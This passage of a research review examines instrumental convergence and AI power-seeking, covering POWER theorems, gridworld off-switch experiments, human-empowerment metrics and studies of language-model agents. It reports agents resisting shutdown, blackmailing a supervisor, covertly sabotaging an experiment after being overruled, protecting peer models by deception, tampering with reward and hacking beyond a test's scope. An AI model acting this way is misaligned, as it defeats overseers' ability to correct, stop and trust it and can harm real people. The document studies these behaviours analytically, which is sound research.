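The constant-sum condition is restrictive because the players' rewards must add up to c for every combination of goals they might have. If Ann's goal changes while Ben's stays the same, her rewards must also stay the same, or the total would no longer be c. So the theorem covers opponents whose interests are exactly opposed, but not agents whose goals vary independently.

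In other games, both players' POWER can rise. Suppose Ann and Ben want to move a heavy table, and each gets 1 if both of them lift and 0 otherwise. While neither lifts, both have a POWER of 0, because lifting alone achieves nothing. If Ben starts lifting, Ann's POWER rises to 1, and if Ann then joins in, Ben's rises to 1 too. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards have the highest possible total POWER. In this example they also have to coordinate, because it is also an equilibrium when neither lifts.

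Most games fall between these two. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, considers several ways to score how well the players' interests agree, but leaves open how such a score relates to POWER. One candidate is the covariance of the players' rewards, but if nothing happens by chance, this is zero even for players who want exactly the same thing.

### A human and an AI on a grid

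Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER on small grids instead of proving theorems about it. They began with a single agent in a 31-cell maze, drawing each cell's reward uniformly between 0 and 1. At a discount rate of 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, because an agent this shortsighted cares only about which cells it can reach next. At 0.99, POWER is highest around the center of the maze, where every cell is fairly close.

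Harris saw this as a hint of competition, since farsighted agents would all value the same few places. But at this discount rate, the POWER of neighboring cells differs by only 0.01 at most.

The two-agent experiments model a human and an AI that learns much faster:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random.
3. Keep that policy fixed and find the AI's best policy against it.
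4. Calculate how much reward each agent then gets from every pair of positions, and average over many draws.

When the two agents' rewards were independent, pairs of positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. On a 3 × 3 grid, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. The human had the most POWER when it stood in the center and the AI was in a corner. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. The maze gave these correlations:

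| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Preventing the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects at the two discount rates. Shortsighted agents both lose options when they stand next to each other, so both benefit from staying apart. A farsighted AI, however, can trap the human in a dead end, and its POWER was highest in positions where it could do this. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

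Harris and simonsdsuo call the pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", but much of it depends on how they define the agents' goals. Each reward is assigned to a pair of positions, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a completely new set of rewards. If each agent instead cared only about its own cell and the two could share cells, neither could affect the other, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The change from −0.32 to −0.45 is better evidence for conflict because it comes from one agent's ability to physically block the other.

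The human also can't adapt to the AI. The human's score measures how well an outdated policy works, not how well the human could do, so it is closer to the suboptimal version of POWER than to the original. Harris and simonsdsuo say they based their conclusions on anecdotal examples, a handful out of hundreds of experiments. They add that the policy they gave the AI while the human was learning affected the results "fairly strongly".

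### When other agents' power is useful

In the same experiments, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was 1 when they always had the same rewards. With shared rewards on the 3 × 3 grid, the human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the center (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because the AI made better use of the central position. Harris also gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation reached zero when that probability was about 0.2, though this threshold depends on how one mixes the two cases.

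*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that agents' objectives in most real strategic interactions are neither identical nor completely opposed, so there is room for both mutual gain and conflict.

Trade can make another agent's power useful even without shared goals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that an AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, and examines whether it would trade with people or steal from them. The choice depends on the AI's incentives, and a patient AI may pay in advance for goods it would otherwise steal.

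A sufficiently patient AI can gain more by trading with people than by taking what they have. Suppose it can either seize everything people have, worth 10, after which they produce nothing more, or trade with them and gain 2 at every step. Trading is worth 2/(1 − γ), so it is better whenever the discount rate γ is above 0.8. Farsightedness often favors avoiding shutdown in the theorems, but here it favors leaving people able to produce. This holds only if the AI can't replace people or force them to keep working, and even then it might leave them productive without leaving them in control.

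*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) challenges the hope that an AI's dependence on people will protect them. It uses bargaining theory, in which each side's share depends on what it would have if cooperation ended. In John Nash's solution, the two sides choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose a human and an AI can produce 10 together. If neither can produce anything alone, each gets 5. If the AI could produce 9 alone, it gets 9.5 and the human gets 0.5. The human's share shrinks as the AI becomes able to produce more alone. Tarsney separately considers an AI within reach of absolute power, which may need no agreement at all.

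Taking power from people also has drawbacks for an AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) acknowledges that an AI shouldn't be expected to disempower humanity if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, but doubts that moderate power would serve open-ended goals as well as enormous power. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* questions the assumption that an AI's internal model of the world will resemble ours. If it doesn't, what the AI finds useful may differ from what people need.

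### Measuring what people can still do

A more direct approach is to measure human power. On AXRP, Filan asked Turner why his method for limiting side effects tracked the robot's abilities and not the human's. Turner said that a human's possible actions are hard to quantify, and that if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much the people's prospects can worsen. But he admitted that a robot's abilities can differ from a human's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

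*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise acts on their own. Oberman rejects Turner's POWER for this purpose because it requires a distribution over reward functions, while the person has one actual set of preferences. Oberman instead defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the AI advises. Turner had considered a similar worst-case definition for games before settling on the one he used with Stavrianos.

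Suppose the person gets 1 for each right choice and 0 for each wrong one. If they know which choice is right but the AI always advises the wrong one, they average 1 − ε per step, where ε is their reliance on the AI. If reliance starts at zero, grows by a tenth of its remaining distance to 1 at each step, and never fades, then after ten steps ε is about 0.65 and the guarantee has fallen from 1 to about 0.35. Oberman proves that greater reliance never raises the guarantee for any goal, provided the AI's messages can recommend anything the person could have done alone.

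The guarantee falls even if the advice is excellent, because it assumes the worst possible messages. Oberman therefore also defines a disempowerment index, which compares what the person could originally have achieved alone with what they can expect as the interaction continues, counting helpful advice as a benefit. In one example, an AI rewarded for approval has no incentive to build up reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. Resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive, but doesn't restore what the person has already lost.

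By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real language model use, treats deference as disempowering only if it leads to things like distorted beliefs or value judgments that aren't authentically the person's own. For society as a whole, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) proposes tracking indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. People could lose influence by these measures even if no AI sought power.

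An assistant can also take power from people it isn't working for. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one user on a 5 × 5 grid and measured the effect on a bystander. They used a version of empowerment that looks three steps ahead. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its total empowerment was lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

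According to the theorem, the bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander often enough for the losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. In experiments with four types of assistant and two training objectives, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander. The rate was 96% when the assistant inferred and pursued the user's goal, and 27% when it maximized the user's empowerment.

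These figures depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, for example, the bystander starts out trapped behind a box, and an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

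*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes making human power the AI's objective. To measure a person's power in bits, they estimate the probability that the person could achieve each of many possible goals, square these probabilities, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has a sum of 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and therefore 0 bits.

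In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive such formulas from axioms and combine the power of different people:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power))

Here ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, P = 0 when two people have 1 bit of power each. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P becomes negative however much power the other gains, so the AI can't make up for taking one person's last bit by empowering the other.

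An AI with this objective might still gain power for itself. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and shares its findings, some of which only it can understand. They also model a person who benefits from the AI's help and has one button to pause it and another to destroy it. For most parameter values, the AI leaves the pause button working, unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or depends too heavily on its help. But it usually disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently reduce the person's power.

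## Tests on reinforcement learning agents

Nearly all the results so far come from proofs or exact calculations, but an agent that learns from rewards may never find the optimal policy. Only experiments can show whether trained agents avoid shutdown for most reward functions, and no published study appears to have tested this directly. The closest studies train agents on a few reward functions in small worlds that contain an off switch or a button that delays shutdown.

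### What a direct test would involve

The theorems fix an environment and count reward functions, so a test should do the same with trained policies. The corridor map, where the robot chooses between Off and a corridor to nine rooms, would be enough. The simplest orbit puts a reward of 1 in one of the twelve states and 0 in the others:

| State with the reward | Reward functions | Optimal choice |
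|---|---|---|
| One of the nine rooms | 9 | survival |
| Corridor | 1 | survival |
| Off | 1 | shutdown |
| Start | 1 | either |

Researchers would train a new agent on each of these reward functions for each of, say, ten random seeds, and count how many of the 120 trained policies avoid Off. They could then sample reward functions from orbits with several different rewards.

The count would need two comparisons. One is with untrained agents, because they will survive if shutdown takes a deliberate action and will usually shut down if they can enter Off by chance at any step. The other is with a reversed map that has nine shutdown states and one room, where agents that respond to the number of outcomes should mostly shut down. If trained agents still survive there, something else about the layout or the algorithm is responsible.

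A test of the theorem about learned goals would also need to put the agent in a new situation after training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* calls for work on how likely its assumptions are to hold.

The number of training runs needed is feasible. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents first learned to maximize empowerment in a gridworld, a small world made of square cells. The researchers then trained the agents further on every possible goal cell, which took 835 runs for each of several algorithms. The experiment is close to the design above, but it tested whether the first stage helped agents reach their goals rather than whether they stayed alive.

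### Calculations on grids

*The Veto Variable* describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" in several settings, including small reinforcement learning gridworlds, for which it cites Harris's software. But that software solves for the best policies directly, so its results don't show how often a trained agent would move to positions with more POWER.

Exact calculations would still be useful in a proper test. If optimal policies avoid shutdown for 90% of reward functions and trained policies do so for 70%, the difference shows how much training has weakened the tendency.

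### An off switch in a warehouse

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated warehouse in which a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point at every step. Its route leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the 100-step episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this environment, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the robot. The detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted robot ends up with about −100, so with a 50% chance of interruption the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29. Pressing the button is therefore much better, and would still be better at any chance of interruption above about 3%.

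Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent here, using the same map and rewards for both. The agent trained with A2C, which adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards that follow, learned to disable the interruption. The agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, learned to accept it.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) prove results that help explain such differences. They consider a supervisor who replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, values an action by adding its reward to the value of the best action available afterwards. If the supervisor makes the robot stand still, a Q-learning agent learns that standing still is a bad action, but it continues to value the robot's position as if the robot could walk on. It ignores the button because it values doing so at 42 points and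 pressing the button at 38. A method that scores whole policies by the reward they actually collect gives −29 for ignoring the button and 38 for pressing it, so an agent trained that way presses it.

Sarsa, a related algorithm, values an action using the next action instead of the best next action. It ignores the supervisor if that next action is the one the policy chose, and takes the supervisor into account if it is the one the robot carried out. Langlois and Everitt point out that agents that ignore the supervisor also fail to account for damage to their own bodies.

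So a learning algorithm can converge on the policy that would be optimal in an environment without the interruption. But this depends on how the interruption works. If the switch cut power to the motors, so that no action moved the robot, Q-learning would learn about the interruption's effect in the same way it learns about walls.

The layout of the environment also affects whether an agent learns to resist interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a robot that a human can interrupt with a red button and steer away from its work. The proposed method hides the lost reward from the robot by giving it rewards as though it were still at work. Under a reduced version of the method, the robot lost reward while it walked back. It could have earned more by disabling the button, but it never learned to do so in 10,000 trials. When the researchers moved the button by one cell and removed the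 reward for standing anywhere except the robot's workplace, the robot disabled the button every time. With the full method, it didn't learn to do this even in the new layout.

All these experiments use one or two reward functions, and other rewards would remove the incentive. If the warehouse robot gained a point for every step and nothing for reaching the goal, it would score highest by staying away from the goal, and an interruption would not lower its score.

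### Buttons that delay shutdown

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a direct test, although its purpose was to test a remedy. Its agents collect coins in gridworlds where each episode ends after a fixed number of steps, unless the agent steps on a button that adds more. In the main gridworld, the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. Ten agents were trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-learning algorithm, and were rewarded with the value of the coins they collected. They nearly always pressed the button, and their choices had an average entropy of about 0.2 bits, the same as for an agent that presses it 97% of the time.

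The ordinary agents behaved as follows in seven of the nine gridworlds:

| Gridworld | Best coin in a short episode | Best coin in a long episode | What the agents chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 2 | 3 | long |
| Spacious | 2 | 3 | long |
| Hidden Treasure | 1 | 3 | long, but they took a coin worth 2 |
| Around the Corner | 1 | 2 | short |
| Fewer for Longer | 3 | 1 | short |
| Equal Value | 1 | 1 | short |
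| One Coin Only | 1 | 1 | short |

The agents extended their lives in three of the seven gridworlds. The researchers designed the gridworlds to illustrate different cases, so this fraction doesn't estimate how common the tendency is. The results do show that the agents didn't acquire a general habit of staying alive. In One Coin Only, for example, they could get the same coin whether or not they pressed the button, and they didn't press it. Each coin disappears when an agent takes it, so extra time is worth nothing once no coins are left. In the theorems, by contrast, an agent that can stay in a state receives that state's reward at every step it stays.

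Thornley and colleagues also varied the reward in a gridworld with two coins, one that went with a short episode and one with a long episode. One coin was always worth 1. They drew the other's value from between 0.01 and 100, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and trained ten ordinary agents for each value. The agents learned to collect coins effectively. But the experiment did not test the counting argument, because neither side had more outcomes and each was the better choice for about half the draws. The same procedure would have tested the argument with nine coins on the long side and one on the short side.

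The remedy is to change the reward. The agent plays the same gridworld many times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same episode length. With the main experiment's settings, an agent that has chosen the long episode ten times in a row gets about 0.59 times the usual reward for choosing it again and about 1.69 times for choosing the short one. Thornley and colleagues prove that, because the agent can't remember which lengths it has chosen, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect the best coins available for that length. Their agents learned to press the button about half the time.

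These agents collected 90% of the value available for the episode length they chose, compared with 94% for ordinary agents. That comparison leaves out the coins they gave up by choosing short episodes. In the main gridworld, an agent that splits its choices evenly collects coins worth an average of 2.5 per episode before discounting, while one that always presses the button collects 3. Thorstad objects more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Thornley and colleagues reply that more advanced agents of this kind would still be useful, because they would work as if they couldn't affect when they were shut down. The gridworlds don't test this claim, since nothing in them happens by chance.

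In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds with A2C and with PPO, a more recent policy-learning algorithm, using five seeds for each, and tested them on 200 unfamiliar gridworlds. Ordinary agents chose one episode length almost every time in each gridworld. In a typical example, the agent went straight to the delay button and then took a coin worth 4, leaving one worth 2. But the reported score measures only how random the choice is, so an agent that always accepted early shutdown would also score zero. One could count how often the same trained agents press the button and compare this with how often pressing is optimal.

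### Text adventures and survival games

Power is harder to recognize in larger games. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. An agent reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points for reaching the game's achievements. A language model labeled the scenes for things like gains in wealth or influence and violations of ethical norms. The benchmark uses these labels to calculate how much power an agent seeks relative to one that chooses at random. Pan and colleagues reported some tension between earning points and behaving ethically.

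This is evidence about the goals that people write into adventure stories. If a story awards points to characters who become rich or take the throne, an agent trained to earn points will seek money and influence, but so would an agent trained directly to want them. To test instrumental convergence, one would have to move the points to other endings, including dull or powerless ones, retrain the agent each time, and see whether it still gathered power along the way.

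The agents in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) maximize empowerment, so power itself is their objective. In the survival game Crafter, they learn to gather many kinds of materials and to kill or dodge enemies. This shows that current algorithms can learn such behavior without a reward for survival. It also supports the idea that resources and survival increase an agent's control over what happens next. But it doesn't show that agents with other goals would learn the same behavior.

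### How learning changes the count

An agent can't learn to prefer an outcome it has never found. Suppose only one outcome on the corridor map is rewarded, and a robot explores for ten episodes. In each, it tosses a coin to choose between Off and the corridor, and if it takes the corridor, it enters a random room. It will almost certainly find a reward in Off, but its chance of finding a reward in one particular room is 1/18 per episode and only about 44% over all ten. A robot that finds nothing and keeps tossing a coin will survive half the time. So only about 72% of the robots with a reward in one of the rooms would survive, although survival is optimal for all of them. With fifty episodes, about 97% would survive.

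The agents in Hidden Treasure had this problem. They learned to press the button and take the coin worth 2, but never found the more distant coin worth 3. Poor exploration may also explain why the agents in Around the Corner took a coin worth 1 and gave up one worth 2. But at the discount rate of 0.9 used there, they were right to leave the better coin if it was more than six steps farther away.

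Short horizons can lead an agent to die on purpose. Turner's thesis mentions one that learned to do this before entering a video game level where points were harder to get at first. Training episodes also end, often after a hundred steps or fewer, so an agent gets no reward for actions that would only help it later, whereas the results about average-optimal policies assume unlimited time.

Habits are harder to predict. Cullen and colleagues' ordinary PPO agents collected about 95% of the value available for their chosen episode length in the training gridworlds but only 67% in the unfamiliar ones. An agent that has memorized routes may walk past an off switch that it would benefit from disabling. Habits can also produce more power-seeking than one would predict from an exact calculation, as they did in the key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained.

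## Tests on language-model agents

Researchers can give a language model a new goal in the prompt, without retraining it, which should make the counting argument easier to test than it was in gridworlds. They could keep the tools and the off switch the same, make a hundred different requests, and count how many lead the model to avoid shutdown. Some requests, such as saving electricity, would have to be ones that shutting down helps fulfill. The best-known studies instead use a few situations in which obeying would interfere with something the model has reason to do. They can show that a model sometimes resists, but they can't measure the share of goals for which it does.

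Resistance to shutdown can also have several causes. Suppose a model disables an off switch while working through a list of sums. It may have inferred that it can't finish the list if it is turned off, which is Omohundro's argument. It may have thought the user wanted the list finished whatever happened. It may be playing the part of a rebellious machine from fiction. Or training may have left it with a habit of removing obstacles, whether or not this helps it finish the task.

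In 2022, researchers gave models questionnaires about whether they would accept things like being switched off. These measure a model's answers, not its actions. In later studies, researchers give models tools and observe how the models use them.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

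The theorems are about what happens across many goals, but all seven hundred agents had the same goal of doing well on a test. Their behavior looks like instrumental convergence only in the informal sense that knowing how a test is scored helps with getting almost any score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that month. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026), reported that AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of its hacking test, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI tested seven models, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. In the most serious case, the Mythos agent used false identities to press a real programmer to accept malicious code. The programmer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

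Melanie Mitchell thinks the agents did what people asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, puts more weight on how agents from several developers repeatedly took unauthorized routes when these looked useful.

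Obedience explains why the agents hacked, but not why in some runs they went beyond their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So a belief that nobody real was involved can't be the whole explanation either. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

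Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking task that the agent can't solve within the rules. This design is useful because an agent that respects the rules has to accept failure.

Anthropic's researchers also examined whether training could produce such behavior. They trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments in which they knew it could earn reward by cheating. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks in simulations based on the July incidents. Afterwards it did, including against a target it had described as real, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. It appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader or when misbehavior wouldn't earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of interest in reward beyond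 the current episode.

This is consistent with the model seeking access as a means to a short-term goal. An agent that cares only about its score in the current episode can benefit from access to other computers, but it gains nothing from staying switched on afterwards, so the results for farsighted agents don't apply to it. The experiment is evidence that training a model by rewarding cheating can teach it to seek access, but it isn't evidence about how many goals favor access.

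Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticizes people who interpret the Hugging Face attack as instrumental convergence, and doubts that the idea is defined clearly enough to have predicted anything. The theorems are precise because they specify an environment and a set of goals, but nobody has specified either for the agents in these incidents.

### One benchmark at sixteen points in training

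If reinforcement learning makes models seek power, tests at successive stages of training might show when they start to. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran such tests on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally was trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

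Each of 16 versions received the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark. The tasks test whether a model evades shutdown, hacks, runs copies of itself, hides unwanted behavior, strategically appears aligned, or acts deceptively. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Stage of training | Answers that counted as instrumental |
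|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

In a larger model of the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

The peak in the middle, at step 200, is uncertain because two model judges hardly agreed on the answers more than chance would predict. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same answers as GPT-4o, and the two agreed on only 55% of them at that step. GPT-4o had counted 46% of the answers as instrumental, so a second judge labeling at random would have agreed with it between 46% and 54% of the time, depending on how many it flagged.

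Agreement was 88% for the final version, but this is weak evidence that the labels are reliable. GPT-4o flagged 9 of the 76 answers, so a second judge that flagged none would also have agreed on 88%. The overall decline has somewhat better support. Between the version trained only to imitate and the final one, 13 tasks stopped counting as instrumental and three started to. Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether harmful wording in some prompts explained the decline, and removing its measurable effect left the difference unchanged. However, they stopped each answer at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reason at greater length, more of their answers may have ended before reaching a plan.

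These results don't contradict the theorems, which give no reason to expect this training to increase power-seeking. A model that solves checkable problems can't get more reward by staying switched on or obtaining resources, unless the training environment happens to allow it. The study does count against the simpler idea that more reinforcement learning always increases power-seeking. As Alparslan and colleagues say, a high score shows that instrumental reasoning appeared in an answer, not that the model has a corresponding goal.

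InstrumentalEval is also a weak measure of resource acquisition, because the judge scores the reasoning in an answer rather than how much an agent obtains. The MACHIAVELLI labels measure acquisition more directly, but they count gains inside adventure stories. In the AISI test, agents left behind real accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, though nobody had set out to measure this.

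A better measure would compare what an agent takes with what its task requires. Suppose an agent can claim up to ten computers, and researchers give it jobs that need one, two or five. If it claims exactly what each job needs, it is only doing its work. If it always claims ten, it may be keeping a reserve or following a habit. Researchers could help tell these apart by telling the agent that no more work will come, which would make a reserve useless.

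### Simulated offices

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests models for harmful behavior in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. The team plans to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this would take away that model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader has overruled it.

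Each of twelve models went through the scenario 20 times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 runs and interfered openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took one covert action. The other ten models took no covert action in 200 runs, but all of them sometimes stepped in without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in two runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13.

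These rates are rough. With 20 runs, 11 cases of sabotage are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues also used some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to refine the scenario, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a version that would provoke sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

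The agent in this scenario interferes on behalf of another model, and its own prospects are the same either way, so its behavior is hard to explain as a means to more power. It looks more like a value that the model applies even after its operators have told it to stop. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) raises the same question. It reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to stop people from shutting down other AI systems. Keeping another system running can be instrumentally useful, but only if that system helps with the task. To test for this, one could make the other system useless or a hindrance and see whether the model still protects it.

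Self-preservation was more clearly at stake in the 2025 study that Lynch and colleagues were following up. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later considered three possible causes of this behavior: safety training had accidentally rewarded it, it had spread from other training, or safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. Given an unfamiliar kind of task, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI systems in the fiction it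 was trained on.

They offer several pieces of evidence for this. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, which would be unexpected if reinforcement learning were the source of the problem.

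Across three scenarios, training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked about as well as the largest set of direct examples.

A model role-playing a threatened machine still reasons instrumentally, because it has to work out that blackmail might prevent the shutdown. The story supplies the wish to survive, or at least the expectation that a machine in this position would have one. The theorems take the goal as given, so using better stories to change the model's expectations doesn't conflict with them.

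The results count against the uniform draw assumed in the 2023 theorem about learned goals, because training the model on giving advice in chats also taught it much about how to act when it had an email account and knew a secret. This effect has limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training.

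### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

The experiment closest to the off-switch examples comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models work through a series of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models received a notice that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more questions.

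Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. According to ScienceAlert, eight of the thirteen models interfered at least once in 1,000 trials, while Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless told to avoid it. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 was more stubborn, as these figures from the two accounts show:

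| What the prompt tells the model | How often Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

Moving the instruction to the system prompt made most of the models more likely to resist, even though developers put standing rules there and those rules should carry more authority than a user's message.

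Palisade attributes this behavior to the models' drive to finish the task. Its spokesman, Petr Lebedev, compares them to a robot that looks both ways before crossing the road because it can't fetch the coffee if a car hits it. Russell made the same argument in 2019, using an off switch instead of a car.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models simply didn't know which instruction mattered more. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes in each of several versions.

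| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% isn't directly comparable with Palisade's figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work or hand in the answers early. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%.

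The model's written reasoning supports their account. In the runs where it failed to comply, the reasoning included statements that it needed to finish its main task or keep its progress. In 89% of the episodes where it had been told to allow shutdown and still didn't comply at once, the reasoning also included speculation that the notice might be part of the challenge.

Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the most resistant model, so ambiguity may not explain that model's resistance. But it tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own environment and found them less effective than the wording it had written. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from how each group phrased the instruction.

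In the discussion that followed, a commenter objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that the model had inferred that staying on would help with its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and had then given more weight to an explicit instruction. This reasoning worried the commenter because developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that a model might avoid shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The investigator thought that the first, combined with a tendency to follow instructions, was enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no difference between the two, because "convergent" means that the same means helps with many different tasks.

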